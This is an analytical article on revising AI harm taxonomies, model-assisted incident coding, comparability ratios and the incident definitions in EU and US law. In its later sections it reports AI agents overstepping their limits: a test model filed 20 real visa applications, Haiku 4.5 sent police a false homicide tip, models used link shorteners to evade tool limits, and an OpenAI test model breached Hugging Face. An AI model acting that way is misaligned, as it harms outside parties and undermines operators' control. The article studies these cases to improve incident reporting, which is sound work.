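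The models did worst at assigning incidents to the risk levels of the EU's AI Act, where four of the eight had a negative kappa. The team had Opus 4.6 read the models' reasoning and propose five clarifications to the prompt, then tested each separately and all five together. With the combined prompt, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human baseline on every taxonomy.

The team wrote and chose the new prompt using the same ten incidents, so that result is weak evidence of how it will perform on others. The Initiative plans a larger study and will set aside human-coded incidents to check later versions. The main page still says that no systematic validation has been completed. The pilot also did not cover the three newest categories, including psychological harm, which CSET had dropped partly because other harms were easier to assess.

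The tracker's trends deserve caution until the larger study is out. For example, the tracker shows the proportion of incidents involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rising every year from 2021 to 2025. That may well be true, but the chart doesn't include a margin for coding error.

### Changing the model changes the coder

One reason Mylius gave for automating the work was that it would let the tracker apply a new taxonomy to old incidents. The tracker has since done this at least once, and apparently twice. Few manual projects could do the same. Once every incident has a code under the new edition, analysts can plot the whole trend on one scale, without a comparability ratio to join the figures from before and after the change. They still need the old codes to explain why a figure published last year has changed.

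Recoding reports can't add facts that the reports lack. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to search the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. For 2024, the model found two matching incidents and estimated two cases. For 2025, it found 12 incidents and estimated between 10,014 and 110,025 cases.

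Six of the 12 were about individual people, so almost all of the total comes from the other six: three reports of safety tests and three broad accounts, one of them based on a statement by OpenAI about its users. The large increase therefore depends on which general statements happened to enter the database, and can't be read as a rise in harm. Mengesha and colleagues treat such counts as a lower bound on harm and separately estimate the number of people exposed.

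A model's training data may also include details of an incident that the reports don't contain. The reviewers in the pilot were told to ignore anything they already knew about an incident. A model can be given the same instruction, but if its training data covered an old case extensively and a new one not at all, the old case could still get fuller codes. Nobody seems to have tested whether this affects the tracker.

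Coder drift can be sudden when the coder is a model, because replacing the model can change every judgement at once, whereas a person's habits change gradually. In April 2025 the pipeline called "the latest version" of Claude Sonnet, so a new release would replace the coder without anyone editing the codebook. By June 2026 the tracker was using Sonnet 4, which was released after Mylius's description, and the Initiative was planning to recode the archive with a different model and revised prompts.

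If it did so when it added the three categories, the model, the prompt and the taxonomy all changed together, and any of them could explain a difference between the June figures and today's. The public description of the 13-category scale names neither the model nor the prompt version. The OECD's incident monitor also uses a model to assign harm type and severity, but its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* at least names the model, OpenAI's o3-mini.

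### Models that make the same mistake

The Initiative ran each model three times on the same incidents. On average, Opus 4.6 gave the same code 94 per cent of the time, and Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, 69 per cent. Low consistency is a good reason to reject a model, because rerunning it would change the counts even if the incidents stayed the same. High consistency is weaker evidence that a model codes well, since it can repeat the same mistake.

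Asking several models helps less than one might expect. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the correct answer often lost the vote.

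*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer tend to share more errors, and so do more accurate models. Upgrading every model in a panel could therefore make each one more accurate but their agreement less informative. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) uses the term "shared-error floor" for the rate at which all the models agree on the same wrong answer. No measure of agreement among the models can detect those errors. Both studies used questions with known answers. Harm categories are vaguer, so models might share errors more or less often when applying them.

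Comparing a model's labels with a person's can uncover such errors. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, had three models sort 6,639 incidents into 20 security risks. A human reviewer then coded 1,200 of the incidents and, unlike the reviewer of the Agent Incident Registry, recorded a first judgement before seeing the models' votes.

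The models' precision, meaning the share of incidents in a category that really belong there, ranged from 93 per cent for prompt injection to 13 per cent for weaknesses in vector databases. An average over all 20 categories would have hidden that. Researchers can use such figures to correct a count:

estimated true count = labelled count × precision / recall

Recall is the share of true cases that the models find. If the models label 100 incidents with a precision of 0.13 and a recall of 0.50, the best estimate of the number of true cases is 26. With a precision of 0.93 and the same recall, it is 186. Lambros and Wilson use a more elaborate statistical model, whose final ranking also reflects the uncertainty in precision and recall.

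However, their direct checks of precision came only from security databases. They had no such checks for the 342 incidents from AIAAIC, which are news summaries and the closest to what a harm tracker codes. Accuracy measured on technical advisories may not hold for journalism.

### The taxonomy of incident responses

*When AI Fails, What's Next?*, a study of how organisations respond to AI incidents, also expanded a taxonomy and used a model to apply it. The study started with an MIT list of 23 kinds of risk mitigation, drawn from published frameworks, and expanded it to 32. The additions include lawsuits, compensation and public denial of responsibility.

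GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, first extracted the reported responses from one news article per incident. It then drafted categories from batches of these extracts. The researchers compared the drafts with the MIT list and decided what to add. Finally, the model assigned up to five of the 32 labels to each of 6,893 records.

The nine new categories account for 37 to 42 per cent of the labels, depending on the database. This large share suggests that the old list was incomplete, but some of the new categories overlap with old ones. For example, "incident investigation", the most common label in all three databases, is close to the existing categories for incident response and for testing and auditing.

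The researchers do not seem to have published counts for the same records under the original 23 categories. Because a model did the coding, this would have needed only a second run with the shorter list. Comparing the two runs would have shown how many of the labels record something new and how many moved from other categories.

Their test with two annotators was much larger than the tracker's pilot, and its 300 records included extra cases of rare categories. Pooled over all categories, kappa was 0.76 between the annotators, and 0.84 and 0.88 between the model and each of them. The tracker's models had the advantage of being compared with a consensus, but these researchers compared their model with individual annotators, so that advantage doesn't explain the higher figures.

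They do depend on two other features of the test. The prompt listed the names of the categories but not their definitions or the rules for choosing between them, and the annotators worked from the same prompt. The test therefore measured how similarly people and the model understand the names. The researchers acknowledge that it can't show whether anyone can apply the definitions. Agreement between the annotators was as low as 0.17, for the category "conflict of interest protections".

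Everyone also worked from the model's extracts, so the kappas don't reflect mistakes made during extraction. The researchers checked for these separately by having another model, Claude Opus 5.5, compare 375 extracted statements with the articles. It judged 86.7 per cent faithful. Most of the others had lost the source's hedging or attribution, an error that could present an allegation as fact before the tracker rates the incident's severity. Because the judge was also a model, a human check of some of its verdicts would have been useful.

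Even an accurate extract can lead to a wrong label. One article reported that ChatGPT had falsely accused a Norwegian man of killing his sons, and also mentioned that Apple had suspended its news-summary tool in the UK. The model labelled the incident as one in which a system had been restricted, although the restriction applied only to Apple's tool. A harm coder could make the same mistake with an article that covers several products.

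### Checks for a model coder

The most useful safeguard is a fixed set of human-coded incidents. At least two people should code each incident independently, and the team should keep their original answers as well as the consensus. The set should be closer in size to the response study's 300 records than to the tracker's ten, with enough cases of each rare harm to measure precision and recall.

Nobody should use these incidents to improve the prompt. Keeping the answers private is also safer, because a future model might otherwise learn them in training. Running the pipeline on the set every few months, even when nothing seems to have changed, would catch a provider's unannounced update. New kinds of incident will need new reference cases, but the original set should stay intact so that scores remain comparable.

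The team should store each code with the exact model version (not just a brand name such as "Claude Sonnet"), the prompt version, the taxonomy edition and the date. It should also keep the text that the model read, since news sites alter and remove articles.

Whenever the model changes, the old and new models should both code the same records. Suppose the old model finds psychological harm in 60 of 500 incidents and the new one finds it in 84. The comparability ratio is 84/60, or 1.4. If the tracker reported 90 such incidents last year with the old model and 130 this year with the new one, the apparent rise is 44 per cent. Multiplying last year's figure by 1.4 gives 126, which leaves a rise of about 3 per cent.

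With 500 records, the 95 per cent interval for that ratio runs from about 1.17 to 1.68, so the real change could be anywhere from a 14 per cent fall to a 24 per cent rise. A team using human coders would have to accept much of that uncertainty, but the old and new models can both code the entire archive if the team runs them before the provider withdraws the old one. A team that uses a model with downloadable weights can keep a copy and avoid this deadline.

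The ratio measures only how much the two models differ, so the team also needs the human-coded set to find out which is closer to the right answer. If the categories are also changing, the new model should code the archive first with the old prompt and categories, and then with the new ones. The first run isolates the effect of the model, and the second adds the effect of the new prompt and categories.

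## What the cases share, and a procedure for revising an AI harm taxonomy

The MIT tracker recoded its whole archive when it changed its severity scale, but its pilot test of agreement covered only ten incidents. The other projects have different gaps.

| Case | Owner of the taxonomy | How it changes | Recoding of old records | Test of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICD revisions | WHO, with its member states | Small changes yearly, new categories every five years | US statisticians recoded nearly all the deaths of 1996 | None, since software did most of the coding |
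| ICD-11 coding trials | WHO; hospitals and national agencies ran the trials | WHO added codes and guidance after the trials | Calgary coders recoded 2,896 charts | Against other coders, nurses or an answer key |
| DSM field trials | American Psychiatric Association | Large editions so far, continuous updates planned | None, though some trial patients were assessed under both editions | Two clinicians interviewed each patient separately |
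| Harm from medical care (MedDRA) | ICH | Two editions a year | Left to users; FDA reports keep their original terms | One study of two coders by 2012 |
| AI Incident Database | Outside groups such as CSET; editors own the tags | Each group revises its own list; editors merge tags | Not as a rule | Two CSET annotators per incident, no published coefficient |
| AIAAIC | A volunteer working group | Weekly rewriting in early 2024, apparently little since | None published | Nine rounds of coding, alpha values unpublished |
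| Child harms and AI agents | Separate research teams and one curator | No fixed schedule | Software can redo some of the agent registry's outside codes | Alpha of 0.73 for child harms, none for the agent registry |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | MIT AI Risk Initiative | No fixed schedule | The full archive | Two reviewers and eight models on ten incidents |

Most of these projects either recoded old records or tested agreement, and neither can replace the other. The DSM-5 researchers came closest to doing both. They published a kappa for each diagnosis and, for some disorders, the share of patients who qualified under each edition.

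### Where the medical model fits poorly

Even professional medical coders in Calgary agreed with each other only moderately after 60 hours of classes and practice. Volunteers who code AI incidents in their spare time will get less training, so their codebook has to require fewer and easier decisions than ICD-11 does.

Medical records are incomplete, but every registered death in the United States produces a certificate, so statisticians know what share of deaths they have coded, whereas there is no full count of AI incidents. According to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the think tank GovAI, the public learned of AI agents' escapes from test environments that year only through independent research and disclosures by AI firms, government evaluators and the companies the agents breached. Operators also miss incidents. Sidhu and colleagues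 cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. Developers of models that anyone can download see even less of what happens to their models. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) want New York to address this by collecting reports from the whole supply chain.

This limits dual coding. A comparability ratio compares two codebooks on the same incidents, so it can't correct for a change in which incidents become public. Such a change may be under way. In October 2026 the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, told companies they must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, note that its statement specified no penalties. If companies comply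 anyway, the number of known agent incidents will rise even if agents behave no worse. If a database records how each incident became public, analysts can at least plot press reports and company disclosures separately.

AI systems also change while keeping the same name. A hip fracture in 1999 was the same kind of injury as one in 1996, but "Claude" covers many models. The unintended actions Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 involved at least three of them, Haiku 4.5, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). A chart of "incidents involving Claude" therefore combines a small, cheap model with some of the company's most capable ones.

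Someone also has to do the next revision. WHO has maintained the ICD since 1948, whereas CSET's annotation project lasted two years. Dual coding 300 incidents by hand, with two people coding each incident under both editions, means 1,200 codings. At ten minutes each, roughly what the Calgary coders needed per chart by the end, that takes 200 hours. A funded research centre can do this every few years, but a volunteer group probably can't do it annually. That is a good reason to publish new editions rarely, or to have a model do most of the recoding and people code a smaller reference set.

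### Do categories based on technology decay into "other"?

Sidhu and colleagues presented their list of open problems at a workshop on AI governance research in Seoul in July 2026. One of the problems is how to choose categories that stay meaningful as the technology changes, without revising them so often that trends become useless. Their example is a list of techniques written before the transformer. Such a list sorts incidents by how engineers built the system, so its categories lose meaning as engineers change their methods.

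Letting annotators add labels as they need them, as in the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy, keeps "other" small but leaves gaps in older records. Technology categories can also become outdated without "other" growing. A "chatbot" in 2019 was often a scripted customer-service window, while one in 2026 may browse the web and fill in forms. Coders would keep using the category and agreeing about it, but it would no longer contain the same kind of system. To notice this, the maintainers would have to reread a sample from each named category every year or so.

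Harm categories should last longer, since new technology mostly creates new ways to injure, defraud or humiliate people and seldom causes a new kind of harm. The AI cases fit this so far. The researchers who studied harm to children mainly added finer types within existing broad categories, and the MIT tracker still has its original ten categories, plus three new ones. This evidence is thin, because both teams were judging their own lists over a few years, and one of the tracker's three additions was psychological harm, which was hardly new when the original list omitted it. The safest response to the warning is to keep technology out of the harm list. A database can store the model's name, version and technique separately, so that people can group them later in whatever way makes sense then.

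Sidhu and colleagues also ask whether categories can be mutually exclusive and cover every case without becoming too coarse to be informative. Of the eight cases, ICD-11 handles this problem best because it keeps its store of specific concepts separate from the lists used for counting.

### Eight steps, and how well each is supported

The cases suggest a procedure, but they support some parts of it much better than others.

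| Step | Standing | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Separate harm from cause | Mostly inference | ICD-11 and several AI taxonomies do it, but none of the trials compared separate questions with a combined one |
| 2. Write exclusion rules | Indirect evidence | One changed coding rule moved about 30 per cent of US pneumonia deaths; Calgary coders without definitions of harm found under a third of what nurses found |
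| 3. Test with coders who did not write the codebook | Indirect evidence | Discussion and shared information raise measured agreement, but nobody has compared authors with newcomers on the same AI incidents |
| 4. Publish agreement for each category | Direct evidence | DSM-5 kappas ran from 0.78 for dementia to 0.20 for generalised anxiety disorder, which an average would hide |
| 5. Set triggers for revision | Inference | None of the eight projects tested one |
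| 6. Admit new types provisionally | Precedent | WHO's emergency codes for COVID-19 |
| 7. Dual-code at each edition | Direct evidence from medicine | It reduced an apparent 30.7 per cent fall in US influenza and pneumonia deaths to 0.7 per cent |
| 8. Keep retired codes | Precedent | MedDRA's non-current terms keep old reports readable |

The order of the steps matters most for dual coding. If a team compares two editions before checking that people can apply the new one consistently, the ratio will partly reflect the coders' habits.

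### Harm or cause? The visa applications

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes Anthropic testing a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and 19 in August. A department official told Curi and colleagues that none of them were processed and that the model had not hacked or compromised any department systems.

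Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) does not name the department. It sorts the company's cases into four groups: running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, accessing data that required a token or a fee, and using link shorteners to evade limits on a tool. All four groups describe what the model did. Anthropic describes the damage in all the cases with a single phrase, "minimal real-world impact".

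A team that saw the visa case might want to add "unauthorised government submission" to its list of harms. To decide, it can ask whether a person could have done the same damage without AI. If a person had sent the State Department 20 half-finished applications, the department would have had the same junk in its system. Only the cause is new, since a model sent the applications because its practice form didn't load. The list of causes may therefore need a new entry, such as "agent acts on a live system during a test", but the list of harms doesn't.

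The false homicide tip from the same disclosure shows why the two lists need to stay separate. Anthropic had asked Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, the model used the police department's form to claim that it might have seen someone matching the suspect's description, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny reports that the submission was flagged as spam and never reached investigators.

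| Question | Visa applications | Homicide tip |
|---|---|---|
| Did harm occur? | None reported | None reported |
| Possible harm | Disruption of a public service | A misdirected investigation, suspicion of an innocent person |
| Cause | Agent submitted a form on a live site | Agent submitted a form on a live site |
| Contributing condition | The practice form failed to load | Instructions did not rule out submitting forms |
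| Number of submissions | 20 | 1 |

Anthropic puts the police tip in its group for sensitive forms, and the visa applications seem to belong there too. But the tip and the applications might have caused very different harms, and a combined category would hide that difference from anyone studying wrongful suspicion.

Classifying the first row requires judgement. The tip looks like a near miss because the spam flag stopped it. The visa applications are harder to classify, since the incomplete forms might have had no effect even if someone had opened them. Coders could reasonably disagree, so the codebook should have a "harm unclear" option. The database also needs a rule for recording this as one incident with 20 submissions. Otherwise one faulty test would count 20 times as much as the police tip.

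If coders record every loss of control of an agent as a harm, the harm axis will repeat the cause axis, and nobody will be able to work out how often such failures hurt someone. Some people would object that losing control is itself a harm. Philadelphia's police took roughly this view of the tip, stressing how serious it is for an AI system to present invented information as a witness's, and they have a point about the seriousness.

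### Writing and testing the definitions

An exclusion rule describes a case that seems to belong in a category and specifies where coders should put it instead. The visa case supports this rule for the category of disruption of public services: "Do not use for an unauthorised submission unless a source reports a delay, a cost or a wrong decision. Record the submission under cause." The best source of such rules is a log of real disagreements, because authors are bad at guessing which of their definitions will confuse people. The rules should carry the same edition number as the categories.

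Next, people who had no part in writing the codebook should use it to code incidents that nobody on the team has discussed. They should work from the original news reports and court filings, without asking the codebook's writers what a definition means. Their questions are useful because each one reveals a defect in the codebook, but answering a question in conversation clarifies the definition only for the coder who asked.

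The team then publishes the four counts behind each category's agreement figure, each category's kappa with its interval, and the share of incidents in the residual categories. It should decide beforehand how to respond to a poor result. One sensible rule is to keep a category with poor agreement in the database so people can find cases, but to use the broader category above it in published trends.

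People often file reports before they know the facts, so some fields should be left for later. Sidhu and colleagues suggest that the number of people harmed, or whether the damage can be repaired, may fit better in a follow-up than in a first report. A coder who must enter a number on the first day will guess. Dates can also be inconsistent. The European Commission's template for serious incidents includes an end date but doesn't formally define it, so one company could enter the day it fixed the system and another the day the harm stopped.

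### When to revise

A growing "other" category is the most obvious trigger for a revision, but in a small database the category can grow by chance. Suppose "other" takes 18 of 300 incidents in one year and 33 of 300 in the next, a rise from 6 to 11 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference is about 0.5 to 9.5 percentage points, so the rise is probably real. With only 100 incidents a year, the same rise could easily be due to chance.

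Someone then has to read the 33 incidents. If they have nothing in common, a new category would not help. But if, say, 12 of them describe people grieving for an AI companion that a company shut down, that harm is a candidate for a new category. The team has to judge how many similar cases are enough, and should choose the number before reading the incidents.

Checking "Other" will not reveal harms that coders have put in an ill-fitting named category, as happened when a drug trial recorded suicidal behaviour as "emotional lability". The team should also consider revising the taxonomy when new coders can't apply a category consistently, when nobody has used a category for two years, or when a yearly reread shows very different cases under one heading.

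Even a justified change should usually wait for the next scheduled edition, because every edition makes some figures hard to compare with earlier ones. *Name it to tame it* reports that the experts behind the OECD's definitions deliberated for more than 18 months. A new kind of harm can spread widely in that time, so coders need a provisional type to record it under until the next edition. The type gets a permanent identifier immediately and sits under an existing category. Grief over an AI companion, for example, would count as psychological harm in the published totals but remain searchable under its own name. At the next edition, the team either confirms the type or retires it.

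Coders should use a separate field to record whether a particular person's grief is alleged or established, to avoid confusion like that over WHO's two COVID-19 codes.

### Splitting a category: a worked example

In a hypothetical taxonomy, "health harm" covers both physical and psychological harm, and each incident gets one code. The next edition makes psychological harm a separate category. Before switching, the team codes 300 incidents from the old edition's last year under both editions. The split affects two of the old categories.

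| Old code | New: health harm | New: psychological harm | New: other harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health harm | 36 | 14 | 0 | 50 |
| Other harm | 0 | 6 | 24 | 30 |

Health harm falls from 50 incidents to 36, a comparability ratio of 0.72. Now suppose the published count of health harm was 100 in the last year of the old edition and 80 in the first year of the new one. The chart shows a fall of 20 per cent. But last year's 100 would have been about 72 under the new edition:

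expected count = 100 × 0.72 = 72

change = 80 / 72 − 1 = 0.11

Health harm, as the new edition defines it, has therefore risen by 11 per cent.

The reliability of that figure depends on the sample size. With 36 of 50 incidents staying in the category, the 95 per cent interval for the ratio is roughly 0.58 to 0.83. The change could be anything from a 3 per cent fall to a 37 per cent rise, before allowing for chance variation in the yearly counts. If the sample had contained 200 health harms and 144 had stayed, the interval would have been about 0.65 to 0.78, or a rise of 3 to 22 per cent. A team that plans to split a category should therefore include more incidents from that category in its sample.

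In the sample, skipping these steps and adding the two new categories together would have overstated the old heading by 12 per cent. Health and psychological harm add up to 56 incidents under the new edition, compared with 50 under the old. Coders using the old edition had put the other six under "other harm" because the distress didn't seem medical enough.

Psychological harm has no ratio because the old edition had no such category to divide by. The team can still use the table to estimate the previous year's count. In the sample, 28 per cent of the old health harms and 20 per cent of the old "other" harms became psychological. If the archive for that year has 100 health harms and 60 "other" harms, the team can expect about 28 + 12 = 40 psychological harms. A count of 50 in the new edition's first year would then be a rise of about a quarter, although a chart of the raw counts would show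 a rise from zero.

Because "health harm" now covers less, the narrower category needs a new identifier. The old identifier becomes inactive, with a note of which categories its incidents were moved to. Overwriting the old codes would save a little space but make the calculation above impossible to check.

### Categories that the law defines

Database editors can revise their own categories, but legislators have fixed some categories in law. The most important laws here are the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act, whose final version adopts California's definition. The two state laws apply to frontier models, broadly the most expensive and capable ones. Sidhu and colleagues point out that none of the three defines the general term "incident".

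| | EU AI Act | SB 53 and the RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Term | Serious incident | Critical safety incident |
| Events that qualify | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | Unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised; loss of control that causes death or injury; some deception of the developer that materially increases catastrophic risk |
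| Time to report | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | In California, 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

The European definition is mostly a list of harms with a severity threshold. California's definition combines causes with harms. For example, losing control of a model qualifies only if someone dies or gets hurt. California's deception clause requires no harm, but it excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it.

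A breach in 2026 showed how much this wording matters. On 16 July, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, announced that someone had infiltrated its systems. Five days later, a joint statement with OpenAI confirmed that the attack came from a model OpenAI was testing, according to Straight Arrow's *Frontier AI models escaped testing safeguards as Trump weighs regulations*. California officials said the breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

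That is not surprising given the wording of the definition, because an AI system broke into another company but no deaths or injuries were reported. In a harm taxonomy, the same event can easily be classified as realised harm to a company through unauthorised access to its systems. Anyone who counted AI incidents from California's reports would miss one of the year's best-known cases.

GovAI reports that OpenAI did notify the EU authorities. OpenAI also asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, blames the governor's veto of an earlier, broader bill.

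Federal agencies have since defined a category that would probably include the breach. In October 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology and two security agencies published voluntary guidance on "control incidents". Hoefer explains that these are events in which an agent, without instructions to do so, takes significant actions that compromise the limits its operator set. An event counts even if it affects no one outside the company, unless an attacker's instructions were the primary cause. The visa applications also look like a control incident, though they would not qualify as a serious incident in the EU or a critical safety incident in California.

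A database can accommodate all of these definitions without adopting any of them as its harm list if it records the facts on separate axes and works out the legal categories from them. For California's third clause, the rule would be "loss of control: yes" and "death or injury: yes", with a check that the system was a frontier model. Software can rerun such a rule whenever a legislature changes the wording. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act, for example, set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, before the state settled on California's definition. Some clauses still need a person's judgement, particularly those that depend on "catastrophic risk".

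The laws also differ from a harm taxonomy in which systems and victims they cover. The RAISE Act identifies frontier models by how much money and computing power went into training them. Matias and Zhang object that this is a poor measure of an agent's danger, which depends more on its autonomy, its tools and where people use it. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed that freely available models running on local machines could power a computer worm. Sidhu and colleagues found that the European Commission's reporting template focuses narrowly on users. But models can also harm organizations that aren't using them, as happened to Hugging Face when a model attacked it and to the State Department when it received the visa forms.

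California is still working out how to sort the reports it receives. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect early choices about sorting to shape the state's approach for years, and SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. GovAI wants the reporting laws to also cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use.

If legislators agree to widen the definition, official counts will jump. Suppose companies have 40 control failures in each of two years, and only the reporting threshold changes. The law makes them report 2 failures in the first year and, after an amendment, 30 in the second. Recoding can't recover the 38 failures that companies didn't have to report in the first year. Analysts can still apply the old threshold to the 30 new reports and compare the result with the earlier 2. That comparison requires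 the facts the old definition depended on, so a regulator that widens its definition should keep collecting them.
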